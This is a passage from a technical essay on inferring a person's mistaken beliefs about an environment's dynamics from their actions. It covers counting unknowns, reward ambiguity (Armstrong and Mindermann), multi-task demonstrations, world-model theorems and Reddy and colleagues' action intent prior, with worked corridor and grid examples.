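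Counting the unknowns shows how far one task falls short of determining a person's internal model. Rawat and Rust count the numbers needed to describe rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together, and find more than a policy can determine. They do not count the unknowns for an observer who already knows the rewards and the discount factor, but doing so takes only a few steps.

Let $|S|$ be the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. In each state, the policy consists of $|A|$ probabilities that add up to 1, so $|A|-1$ of them are free. Unlimited data on one task therefore fix $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers. The internal dynamics have $|S|$ probabilities for each state and action, one for each possible next state, and these also add up to 1. That leaves $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ unknowns. For $n$ tasks to supply at least as many numbers as there are unknowns,

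$$n\,|S|(|A|-1) \;\ge\; |S||A|(|S|-1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \;\ge\; \frac{|A|\,(|S|-1)}{|A|-1}.$$

A seven-by-seven grid with four keys has 49 states. Its unrestricted dynamics have 9,408 unknowns and each task supplies 147 numbers, so the observer needs at least 64 tasks in general. Even for the corridor, the observer needs at least eight tasks.

The number of tasks needed grows with the number of states because each task provides little information about any one action. A task assigns a value to every possible next state, and the person's choices depend only on the average of those values, weighted by the probabilities they believe. In a grid of 49 cells, one average cannot determine the 48 unknown probabilities. Adding more keys lowers the minimum number of tasks only slightly, and it always stays above 48.

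Sixty-four tasks might still not be enough. Two tasks with nearly the same reward give the observer nearly the same information. The count also assumes that the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in every state, but a real log has gaps, particularly in states the person rarely visits.

The observer may need far fewer tasks if the internal dynamics are deterministic. Each action in each state then leads to one of 49 cells, so there are $49^{196}$ possible models of the grid. This number has 332 digits but is finite, so a frequency known exactly can in principle distinguish all the models. In the corridor, the swapped keys and the certain jump are both deterministic, and they lead to different frequencies. A belief in an uncertain jump produces exactly the same frequencies as the swapped keys, but a deterministic model rules it out.

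One task could therefore be enough in principle, provided that no two deterministic models lead to the same behaviour. But ties in value are common in symmetrical places. If the goal is in the middle of a grid, the cells just to its left and right are often worth the same, so we cannot tell from the person's choices which of the two they expect to enter. Other models may imply such similar action frequencies that we could not distinguish them using any realistic log.

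### When the reward is unknown too

So far the observer has known what the person wants. Without that knowledge, the observer can't learn anything about the person's internal dynamics from their actions alone, because any dynamics can fit those actions under some reward.

Rawat and Rust give a simple reward that reproduces any policy, $R(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$, which treats people as preferring the keys they press more often. If a person presses left 71% of the time in cell 3, the reward there is $-0.34$ for left and about $-1.25$ for right. The exponentials of these two rewards add up to 1, so the value of being in cell 3 is $\log 1 = 0$, and the same is true of every other cell. Since the future is worth 0 wherever the person ends up, it makes no difference where they think a key will take them, and $T$ drops out of the Bellman equation.

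Even with more believable rewards, different internal models can lead to the same actions. In cell 3, someone who understands the keys and wants to reach cell 1 presses left 71% of the time, and so does someone who mixes up the keys and wants to reach cell 5. A helper who chose the wrong explanation would take the person to the wrong end of the corridor.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations, so it would also include false internal dynamics. Their observer already knows the real environment and everything the person would do in it, so more data would not remove the difficulty.

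Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed behaviour. The observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that a helper who knows nothing about the reward cannot avoid risking a large loss. Whatever the helper does, under some reward the loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause under any reward.

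One response to planners that ignore what the person wants is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward. Such a program can also generate the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.

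Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum, each taking only a few more lines to write down than the behaviour itself. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed habit. In the second, the person wants only to press the keys they do press and never thinks beyond the current press. In the third, the person hates pressing those keys and always picks the worst option available.

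A sensible explanation probably needs many more lines. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person's planning would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer several similar arguments that sensible explanations are longer, but they state this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

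They do prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the reward with its sign flipped and a planner that flips it back before using it. The two flips add only a few lines of code in any ordinary programming language. A preference for short explanations therefore cannot show whether the person is trying to reach cell 5 or trying to avoid it very incompetently. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

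Watching the person in more environments helps if the observer knows how the person plans. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. But if the planner is unknown, more environments can't rule out the flipped reward and flipped planner, which together make the same predictions as the originals in every environment.

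### Which assumptions get round the problem

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, which they say cannot be learned from observation alone.

Reddy and colleagues make a strong assumption of this kind, that people plan nearly optimally with their internal dynamics. It rules out a person who follows a fixed habit or always picks the worst option. It is not enough when the reward is unrestricted, because the reward $\log \pi$ still fits everything. So they first learn the dynamics on tasks with known rewards, then use those dynamics to infer rewards on new tasks. In a simulated grid world, they also tried learning the reward and the internal dynamics together.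 This did better than random guessing but much worse than learning the dynamics first, which they see as support for Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis.

Knowing the reward would also let the observer rule out the flipped planner. If the observer asks the person to reach cell 5 and the person heads there as directly as their beliefs allow, the person is evidently not choosing the worst option. The observer still has to assume that the person accepts the goal and will plan the same way when pursuing their own goals.

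It is also an assumption that mistakes come from beliefs, and relying on it is risky. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes three failures in which a language model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction anyway.

Another way to choose between models that fit the same actions is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose full house loses only if her opponent, Bob, has four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These explanations give Alice opposite rewards and beliefs, but the same action. An observer who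 could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell the explanations apart, if they correctly understood what each part of her reasoning represented.

In everyday life, we could learn more about what Alice wants by watching her choose when she knows what Bob is holding, because a false belief about his hand couldn't then explain her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work for a human Alice, but only because people already make so many normative assumptions about one another.

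### Known rewards in economics: the tennis serve

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen next match the real probabilities. The internal dynamics then equal the real dynamics, so only the reward remains to be inferred. To study false beliefs, economists have to replace this assumption with another restriction.

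One option is to choose a setting where the reward is hardly in doubt. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how top professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. The server wants to win the service game, so winning it counts as 1 and losing it as 0. The state includes the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the two previous first serves. The relevant beliefs are how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

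Knowing the reward was not enough here either. A model that did not restrict the serving strategy or these chances would have needed 4,536 numbers for each pair of players, far too many for the data. Anderson and colleagues used a formula with 32 numbers for the beliefs and one for the randomness of the choices.

They also had to decide how far ahead a server plans, so they tried models in which the server considers the whole game, only the current point or only the current serve. They nearly always rejected the whole-game model because it required beliefs that were too pessimistic compared with the results of actual serves. The single-point model fitted best in most cases. The same serves therefore imply different beliefs depending on the assumed planning horizon, which in practice determines whether the reward is for winning a game or a point.

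Anderson and colleagues conclude that poor choices of direction come mainly from false beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than from an inability to plan. They estimate that Nadal would have won 91.5% of his service games against Djokovic, instead of 71%, if he had always chosen the best direction and Djokovic had not adapted. But the evidence for false beliefs is less direct than this suggests, because the estimated beliefs had to fit the results of the serves as well as the directions, which pulls them toward the real chances. When Nadal served to Federer, a single set of chances fit both the directions and the results about as well as a more flexible model that described the two separately ($p = 0.99$). That comparison gives little sign that Nadal's beliefs differed from the real chances.

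### Inferring the reward and the beliefs together

In most economic decisions, an observer does not know the reward in advance. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) shows that the observer can sometimes recover both the reward and people's beliefs by watching how people act as a deadline approaches.

In the corridor, a deadline helps distinguish two people who would otherwise behave identically. With one press left in cell 3, someone who has swapped the keys knows that cell 5 is out of reach and presses each key with equal probability. Someone who expects the uncertain jump still has a 52.6% chance of reaching the goal and presses left 93% of the time.

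The corridor's reward is known, whereas An and colleagues have to infer it. They assume that it depends only on the current state and action and stays the same over time. If $\pi_t$ is the policy at time $t$, the softmax rule gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(a|s)}{\pi_t(b|s)} = R(s,a) - R(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bigl[T(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,b)\bigr]\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

As the deadline gets closer, the value of the future changes, but the rewards and beliefs do not. Subtracting one period's equation from the next removes the rewards and leaves an equation that links the change in people's choices to their beliefs and to the changing value of the future. A second set of equations connects the future values from one period to the next, so An and colleagues can eliminate the future values too and solve for the beliefs. They then use the beliefs to solve for the rewards.

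The solution also requires the observer to know the discount factor and the distribution of the hidden influences on each choice. The reward for one action must be fixed in advance, usually at 0. The observer must also know the person's beliefs about the effects of one action in at least one state. An and colleagues suggest this might be reasonable where beliefs are known to be accurate, citing a survey in which people's expectations of survival matched the official statistics at age 68. Under these conditions, and if people's choices vary enough, the method needs $2J$ consecutive periods of data for $J$ states. If the observer knows the person's beliefs about one action in every state, $J+1$ periods are enough.

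When there is no deadline, people's choices do not change over time, so An and colleagues need another source of variation. They add a second feature, such as a condition in the wider economy, and assume that people know how it really changes and that the reward depends on it linearly. Moving from the feature's first value to its second then changes the reward by as much as moving from its second to its third. Subtracting one change from the other cancels the reward, and the remaining differences in people's choices reveal their beliefs. In this version, the observer must again know the person's beliefs about one action in every state.

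An and colleagues applied their approach to American survey data on whether women worked. They divided household income into low, medium and high. According to their estimates, people with low incomes were too optimistic about moving up, and people with high incomes were too pessimistic about falling. With accurate beliefs, women in the low and medium groups would have been more likely to work and women in the high group less likely.

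These estimates are valid only if people keep the same false beliefs while they see their own incomes rise and fall. If people learn from experience, their choices change as they learn. The equations leave this out, so the effects of learning may be wrongly attributed to a fixed belief.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, find a similar limit in one-off choices, where people start with some belief about the options and learning more takes effort. With enough variation in the data, an observer can recover that starting belief if people do not differ in unrecorded ways. If they do, the observer can recover it only by assuming that it is not too far from the truth.

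## Demonstrations on several tasks

In the corridor, believing in swapped keys and believing in an uncertain jump lead to exactly the same key presses when the goal is cell 5, so the observer can't tell which belief the person holds. Suppose the observer now asks the person to reach cell 4 instead. Reaching it is worth 5 and ends the attempt, and the person again presses left.

This doesn't rule out the jump, even though jumping would overshoot the goal, because the person might plan to jump to cell 5 and then step back. Someone who believes in the jump and thinks the keys are swapped everywhere else also believes that no key leads straight from cell 3 to cell 4. Left is still their better choice, but the new goal changes how often they press it.

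| What the person thinks the left key does in cell 3 | Left presses there when the goal is cell 5 | Left presses there when the goal is cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves one step right | 71% | 80% |
| Jumps to cell 5 with a 52.6% chance, otherwise moves to cell 2 | 71% | 66% |
| Jumps to cell 5 | 80% | 73% |

If the person has swapped the keys, about 65 presses in cell 3 with the new goal would give expected odds of 20 to 1 against the uncertain jump. The observer would need fewer presses if each attempt allowed only one. Someone who has swapped the keys would then press left 99% of the time, while someone who believes in either kind of jump would think cell 4 was out of reach and press at random. Ten left presses in a row would be more than 950 times as likely from someone who has swapped the keys as from someone who believes in a jump.

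Multi-task training applies this idea to a whole model by fitting one internal dynamics model to the person's behaviour on several tasks with different rewards. A strange belief that explains their actions on one task may fit their actions on the others badly.

Cell 4 is a good second goal because the person expects the left key to take them there. When the goal was cell 5, cell 4 had a middling value, so a gamble between a better cell and a worse one could be worth the same. Now every other cell is worth less than cell 4. If the person instead believed that the left key led to a gamble, and their other beliefs stayed fixed, they would press it less often.

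### The grid-world experiment

Reddy and colleagues tested multi-task training on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid. Four keys move the user one cell up, down, left or right. Reaching the target brings a large bonus, moving closer brings a smaller reward, and leaving the grid brings a large penalty. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps. Any of the 49 cells can be the target, so the grid provides 49 tasks.

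One simulated user was wrong about the keys in the same way everywhere, and might believe that "left" moved them down wherever they were. Another was wrong in different ways in different places, and might believe that "left" moved them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. There are 24 ways to match four keys to four directions, but if the match can differ in every cell, there are about $4 \times 10^{67}$ possible users. Both users planned almost perfectly given their false beliefs, but did badly in the real grid.

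Reddy and colleagues gave the program 1,000 demonstrations of each training task and varied the number of tasks from 1 to 49. They gave it the rewards, but no information that the users had scrambled their keys. The program had to estimate a table of 9,604 probabilities, one for each combination of cell, key and next cell. The grid is small enough for the program to check the Bellman equation at every cell and key, so it needed neither of the shortcuts for continuous states.

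Reddy and colleagues measured how accurately the finished table predicted the next cell the user expected. They also measured how often the user reached the target when a program used the table to replace each key press with one that would actually have the effect the user expected.

Accuracy, averaged over ten random runs, rose with the number of training tasks, and the assistance helped the simulated users. The program learned the uniform scramble much more easily than the one that varied from place to place. This is a little surprising, because the table has separate entries for every cell, so the program could not copy what it learned in one cell to another. One possible reason is that the two users move through the real grid differently, leaving different gaps in the log, but the experiment did not test this.

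The experiment also does not show how much of the gain came from the variety of tasks. Each extra task added 1,000 demonstrations, so the program had 49 times as much data with 49 tasks as with one. A comparison with 49,000 demonstrations of a single task would separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. The corridor example suggests that variety matters in its own right, because no amount of data on one task can break an exact tie. But more data does help to distinguish beliefs that lead to nearly the same behaviour, so it may account for some of the gain.

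The grid offers 49 tasks, fewer than the 64 needed to determine unrestricted dynamics. The program could still do well because each user expected every key to lead to one definite cell, and when all 49 tasks were used, one of them had that cell as its target.

### When extra tasks mislead

Multi-task training depends on the observer knowing the reward for every task. Suppose the person in the corridor has swapped the keys and keeps aiming for cell 5 when asked to stop at cell 4. They press left 71% of the time on both tasks. The observer, who thinks the second goal is cell 4, expects 80% from someone with swapped keys and 66% from someone who believes in the uncertain jump. Since 71% is closer to 66%, after about 240 presses on the second task the observer could expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a jump that the person does not believe in.

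The tasks also have to favour different outcomes. If the second task is to reach cell 5 again, but for a prize of 10 instead of 5, the person presses left 94% of the time under swapped keys and 93% under the uncertain jump. The observer would need more than 4,000 presses to tell the two internal models apart with any confidence, compared with about 65 when the goal is cell 4.

A person who learns between tasks causes a different problem. Suppose they mix up the left and right keys during the first task, notice the mistake, and use the keys correctly during the second. In cell 3 they press left 71% of the time when the goal is cell 5, and 20% of the time when it is cell 4. A program that assumes fixed beliefs must find one set of dynamics in which the left key is good for reaching cell 5 and bad for reaching cell 4. One candidate is that left jumps from cell 3 to cell 5 while right moves one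 step right. This predicts that they press left 66% and 34% of the time, and twenty presses on each task would often not be enough to reject it. The observer could guard against this by repeating the first task at the end, since no fixed belief can explain a person who mostly presses left the first time and mostly presses right when the task is repeated.

Pooling data from several people can produce a belief that none of them holds. Suppose one person believes the keys are swapped and another does not. On the way to cell 5, the first presses left 71% of the time in cell 3, and the second 29%. If their data are pooled in equal amounts, the presses split evenly, as they do for every other goal, and the natural inference is a belief that both keys do the same thing. In their study of human players, Reddy and colleagues pooled data from earlier participants, but they later fitted a model to each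 player's own data and checked that the result was the same.

Finally, the log has to cover the states that matter, and false beliefs make this harder because they lead people to the wrong places. Someone who believes the keys are swapped and starts in cell 3 needs about 100 presses on average to reach cell 5, while someone who understands the keys needs about four. About 45 of those 100 presses happen in cell 1, at the wrong end of the corridor, and only 5 in cell 4, next to the goal. Starting some attempts in cell 4 would provide more data there without changing the tasks.

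### What success at many goals reveals

Theorists have also used many goals to work out how the world itself behaves from the choices of someone who succeeds in it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent, human or machine, can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an approximate copy of the real dynamics. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to be completed in order, and the agent's chance of success on each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

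To extract the dynamics, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals and notes which one its first action serves. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. Suppose that a step on an icy path succeeds 70% of the time. The observer asks the agent to attempt it ten times and lets it choose between two targets, exactly $r$ successes or exactly $r+1$. The larger target is more likely whenever $r+1$ is below $11 \times 0.7 = 7.7$, so an agent that always chooses correctly will prefer seven successes to either six or eight. The observer can tell from these choices that the probability lies between 7/11 and 8/11, or 0.64 and 0.73, without watching anyone take the step.

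Richens and colleagues show that for each real probability $P$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.10 if the agent is perfect and at most 0.14 if it achieves only half the best possible success rate. Longer goals give better estimates because a small mistake about one step can change which long plan seems best. An agent can still be ignorant of rare events, since the error may be large compared with their probability.

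Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond these conditions and also covers less general agents.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only known to be good at goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy puts no useful limit on the real probabilities. Its choices show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely. Someone who follows the softmax rule reveals more, as the pupil at the dynaturtle's corner did, but here the observer must know how careless the person is, unlike the observer of the icy path.

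An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), involves changing the agent's environment instead of its goal. It applies to an agent that still chooses well after someone alters part of its environment and tells it about the change. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two drugs, where the first works only if a hidden factor is present and the second only if it is absent. The observer sets the probability that the factor is present and gradually raises it until the agent changes drugs. If the agent switches at 40%, it must treat the first drug, when it works, as 1.5 times as effective as the second, because $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6 \times 1$. From many such switch points, the observer can work out the causes and probabilities that matter to the agent's reward. The recovered model is exact for a perfect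 agent, and for a nearly perfect one the possible error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of perfect performance.

The observer must know the reward here too. The theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as predictions, so it does not apply to someone moving along a corridor. It also assumes that the observer can see the agent's exact policy as often as they like. In September 2026, Levine listed an open problem about how many experiments an observer would need if each one showed only a single, randomly chosen action.

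### Why a mistaken person is the hard case

These theorems recover the real dynamics because an agent with a badly wrong model would fail at some of the goals. Someone who thinks the icy step succeeds only 30% of the time would prefer three successes to two or four, and the same procedure would estimate the probability at 32%. This is far from the real probability but close to what the person believes, which is what an observer of internal dynamics wants to know.

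The theorems do not guarantee this second kind of answer. Richens and colleagues need no assumption about how the agent reasons, because its success ties its choices to the real world. A person with false beliefs does not succeed, so the observer has to assume instead that they choose sensibly given their beliefs. If the person picked three successes because they misjudged the odds of a long series, the estimate of 0.32 would describe neither the path nor their belief about a single step.

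Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as successful. At least one probability in that model must differ from the real one by more than an amount that depends on how badly the agent really does. For example, suppose a perfect agent would always reach a set of ten-step goals. If the actual agent achieves at most half the best possible success rate in reality, but 90% in the false model, some probability in that model must be wrong by more than 0.02.

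Lu and colleagues take the existence of this false model as a warning that behaviour alone can't reveal the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues make use of the same possibility, since they are looking for a false model in which the person's behaviour makes sense. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that the person believes it. Lu and colleagues say that when an agent performs badly, they cannot tell whether the cause is poor planning or a wrong model.

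They respond by certifying a model one transition at a time. They set the agent goals that depend on a single transition, such as opening a door with a key, and accept the estimate only if the real probability falls within the range implied by the agent's choices. The observer must therefore already know the real probability, from a simulator or records. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. The agent often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper lay on transitions that had failed the test.

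Lu and colleagues' simulated agents resemble people with false beliefs, because each agent planned with its own incomplete model, built from a limited number of random steps. In a smaller world with 20 states, the estimates for certified transitions became more accurate as the goals grew longer, while the error for uncertified ones stayed high. But Lu and colleagues measured error as the distance from the real probabilities, so an estimate that perfectly matched an agent's false belief would have counted as a large error. Comparing the estimates with each agent's own model would be a better test of whether the method can infer beliefs.

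Certification could show where a person's beliefs match reality, which would narrow the search for misconceptions but not identify them. In the corridor, someone who has swapped the keys would fail the test at nearly every cell, and the observer would still need further tasks and an assumption about planning to find out why.

### Changing the environment instead of the goal

The reverse problem is to infer what someone wants when the dynamics are known. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour here, and Rawat and Rust describe a large family of them. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

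$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The new reward adds a bonus when the person enters a state with a high $h$ and subtracts the same amount when they leave. Over a long plan these adjustments cancel, apart from a fixed amount that depends on where the person starts, so the best policy stays the same. But $T$ appears in the formula, so the adjustments are specific to one set of dynamics. If the dynamics change, the two rewards can lead to different behaviour, which is why a second environment can identify the reward, as in the proof by Cao and colleagues.

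A second environment helps to identify the reward only if the person's internal dynamics change along with the real ones. For example, suppose two people in the corridor both press the right key most of the time, one because they want to reach cell 5 and the other because they like the key. If the observer swaps what the left and right keys do and tells them both, the first person starts pressing left and the second keeps pressing right. But if the first person doesn't hear about the change, they also keep pressing right, and the observer wrongly concludes that they like the key.

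Demonstrations take up people's time, so it matters which environments the observer chooses. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method that first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where the remaining uncertainty about the reward would make the most difference to the best policy. They prove that, once the first phase is over, the worst loss from acting on the estimated reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

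In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as simple cycling did from 100. The full method caught up after about 60 demonstrations, which suggests the first phase was longer than necessary. In a separate test where all the environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing between them made almost no difference.

The program often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert stuck in such a maze moves at random, which shows that no cell they can reach is better than another. The results come from small simulated worlds, and the guarantees assume that the expert plans almost perfectly and knows the dynamics of each maze.

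An observer of internal dynamics could choose tasks in a similar way, by calculating how often a person with each candidate belief would press each key and picking the task where these predictions differ most. In the corridor, this favours a task with a single press toward cell 4 over one with a larger prize at cell 5. As with the blocked mazes, the task is informative partly because some people would think it impossible. Someone who expects the left key to jump to cell 5 sees no way to reach cell 4 in one press, so they press at random, which reveals their belief.

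## The action intent prior

Each extra task takes more of a person's time, and the observer might need 64 tasks in a grid of 49 cells. Reddy and colleagues propose a second form of regularisation, the action intent prior, which needs no further demonstrations. It assumes that people intend each action to do what some available action really does. A player may be wrong about which button moves a character left, but doesn't expect any button to do something that no button can do.

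The prior builds the internal dynamics out of the real ones:

$$T_\phi(s'|s,a) = \sum_{b} f_\phi(b|s,a)\; T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,b)$$

Here $a$ is the action the person takes and $b$ is the action they intend. The function $f_\phi$ gives the probability of each intended action for a given state and action taken, and these probabilities add up to 1. The program adjusts $f_\phi$ and calculates $T_\phi$ from $f_\phi$ and the real dynamics, so the observer has to know those dynamics beforehand.

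Suppose a game controller has four buttons that move a character one cell up, down, left or right. The player is used to a different layout, and is 80% sure that the left button moves the character down and 20% sure that it moves the character left. Then $f$ for the left button is 0.8 for "down" and 0.2 for "left". By the formula, the player gives the cell below a probability of 0.8, the cell to the left 0.2 and every other cell 0. If the player knew every button, $f$ would match each one to itself and the internal dynamics would equal the real dynamics.

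In the five-cell corridor, the prior rules out both the certain and the uncertain jump from cell 3 to cell 5, because neither key makes that move. The prior keeps the belief that the keys are swapped, so the observer no longer needs a second goal to choose between swapped keys and the uncertain jump.

Reddy and colleagues describe the prior as limiting the person's expectations to states that are reachable under the real dynamics. The formula is stricter when actions have random effects. If each button works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the character where it is, every mixture of buttons includes a 10% chance of staying put. The prior therefore excludes a player who thinks the buttons always work, even though that player expects to reach only reachable cells.

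In another way, the prior is quite permissive, because it treats a player who is wrong about every button as no less likely than one who is right about every button. They also say it makes the internal dynamics similar to the real ones, but it has no penalty that grows with the size of the error, unlike the soft priors in the next section.

### Fewer unknowns, fewer tasks

Without the prior, the observer has to estimate a probability for every possible next state. With it, there are only as many possibilities as there are actions. For each state and action, $f$ has $|A|$ probabilities that add up to 1, which makes $|S||A|(|A|-1)$ unknowns in total. Each task still supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers, so

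$$n\,|S|(|A|-1) \;\ge\; |S||A|(|A|-1), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n \ge |A|.$$

The number of states cancels out. A larger grid has more unknowns, but each task also reveals more.

| What the observer assumes about a seven-by-seven grid with four keys | Unknowns | Minimum number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A key might lead to any cell | 9,408 | 64 |
| A key does what some key really does, and confusions can differ in each cell | 588 | 4 |
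| A key does what some key really does, and confusions are the same everywhere | 12 | 1 |

In the last row, a single task supplies 147 numbers for only 12 unknowns, so one may be enough.

These minimums are necessary but may not be sufficient, because some tasks add no information beyond what others provide. Suppose all four targets are in the middle row of the grid, and the user believes that the keys cover all four directions in every cell. From any cell in that row, the cells just above and below are equally good for every target, so we cannot tell from the user's choices there which key they think goes up. An and colleagues face the same difficulty in their work on economic decisions, and their proofs rule out redundant equations by requiring certain matrices to be invertible.

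Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide a check on these counts by studying an easier problem, in which the observer can read an agent's Q-values directly. They prove that one typical goal is then enough to recover deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, their guarantee needs at least as many goals as states, or 49 in the grid. Counting the unknowns gives almost the same figure, because each state and action has 48 unknown probabilities and each goal supplies one equation for them. Under the action intent prior, the same count falls to three. An observer who sees only choices needs a fourth task, because choices reveal only the differences between Q-values.

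Letcher and colleagues also show that when there are too few goals, the simplest form of their program returns whichever matching model is closest to its starting guess. An observer who leaves out an explicit prior may therefore still be using that starting guess as one.

### Mixed results in the grid world

Reddy and colleagues tested the prior on both simulated grid-world users, one with a uniform scramble and one whose scramble varied from place to place. With the prior, the program had to fill in a table of 784 entries for $f$, one for each combination of cell, key and intended key, instead of 9,604 probabilities.

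The prior could make the inferred dynamics more accurate for the user with the uniform scramble, but its effect varied for the other user. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the prior helps when the internal dynamics are similar to the real ones, and is less dependable when the two are very different.

This description of how the two users differ is doubtful. A random shuffle of four keys leaves one key in its proper place on average, whether the whole grid shares one shuffle or each cell has its own. So in any one cell, each user is wrong about three of the four keys on average, and neither is expected to be closer to reality.

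The prior allows both users' beliefs. If the second user thinks that "left" moves them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half, $f$ can be 1 for "down" in every top cell and 1 for "right" in every bottom cell. This reproduces the user's internal dynamics exactly, so the mixed results cannot be due to the prior excluding what the users believe.

The experiment did not test other causes, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is that the second user's demonstrations covered the grid less well. The key this user presses to go right may really move them left in one cell and right in the next, so they could go back and forth between the two cells for much of an attempt. In a cell with no recorded presses, the prior narrows the possibilities to what the four keys really do, but the observer has no evidence for choosing among them. How much the prior helped would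 then depend on where the user got stuck.

The small penalty weight of 0.002 may also have contributed, because it lets the Q-values match the user's habits even if the dynamics are wrong. Under the prior, each key's predicted value must lie between the values of neighbouring cells, which are often close together, so correcting $f$ may reduce the penalty very little. This would affect both users, so it could explain a small benefit but could not by itself explain a difference between them.

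Starting the same number of attempts in every cell would test the first explanation, and repeating the experiment with a larger weight would test the second. Until someone runs these tests, the grid world experiment is only weak evidence about when the prior works. The evidence is also limited because Reddy and colleagues tried the prior only in the grid world, where it could represent both users' beliefs perfectly.

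### A belief that no available action matches

The simulated user who ignores inertia is a harder case. This user expects the point to stop after every key press. Suppose the point in the navigation task is at horizontal position 0.50 and moving right by 0.03 per step.

| Key | Real horizontal position and velocity one step later | What the user expects |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.53, moving 0.02 | 0.52, at rest |
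| Right | 0.53, moving 0.04 | 0.54, at rest |
| Up or down | 0.53, moving 0.03 | 0.53, with no horizontal motion |

In reality, no key takes the point to 0.52 or stops it. Every mixture of the keys' real effects puts the point at 0.53, with an average velocity between 0.02 and 0.04. A program that uses the prior must therefore infer that the user expects the point to keep moving, which they do not. It must also leave out their belief that a key press moves the point immediately.

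The program can then explain the user's mistakes only as confusion about the keys. In the earlier example, the point is at 0.45, moving right by 0.06 per step, and the target is at 0.55. The user presses right, while someone who understood inertia would press left. Under the prior, the natural explanation is that the user thinks the right key does what the left key does.

If the target is at 0.80, the user presses right again, and this time so would someone who understood inertia. This press suggests that the user thinks the right key pushes right. But $f$ depends only on the state and the action, which are the same in both tasks, so it can't give the key a different meaning in each. The program could treat the user as unsure what the keys do, but it would then predict nearly random presses, and the user pressed right both times. It could also attribute further confusions to the user in later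 states, or match the presses and leave a Bellman error. A teacher who trusted the result might relabel the keys when the user needs to learn to brake.

The prior also excludes the Aristotelian rule that diSessa's pupils used. When the dynaturtle is moving upward, no single turn or kick sends it straight to the right, so the observer could not infer the rule no matter how many sideways kicks the log contained.

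This example also shows a problem with Reddy and colleagues' description of $f$ as the action the person would have taken with perfect knowledge of the real dynamics. At 0.45, that action is left for one target and right for the other, so it depends on the goal, but $f$ does not. In the formula, $f$ works more like a belief about what each button does.

### Solving the real task first

One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether a simpler method would do. The observer would first solve the task under the real dynamics, to find out what a well-informed person would do, and then learn which actions the person substitutes for those. One way to write this is

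$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_{b} g(a|s,b)\,\pi^{\text{real}}(b|s),$$

where $\pi^{\text{real}}$ is the softmax policy of someone who knows the real dynamics, and $g$ is the probability that the person presses $a$ when that policy calls for $b$.

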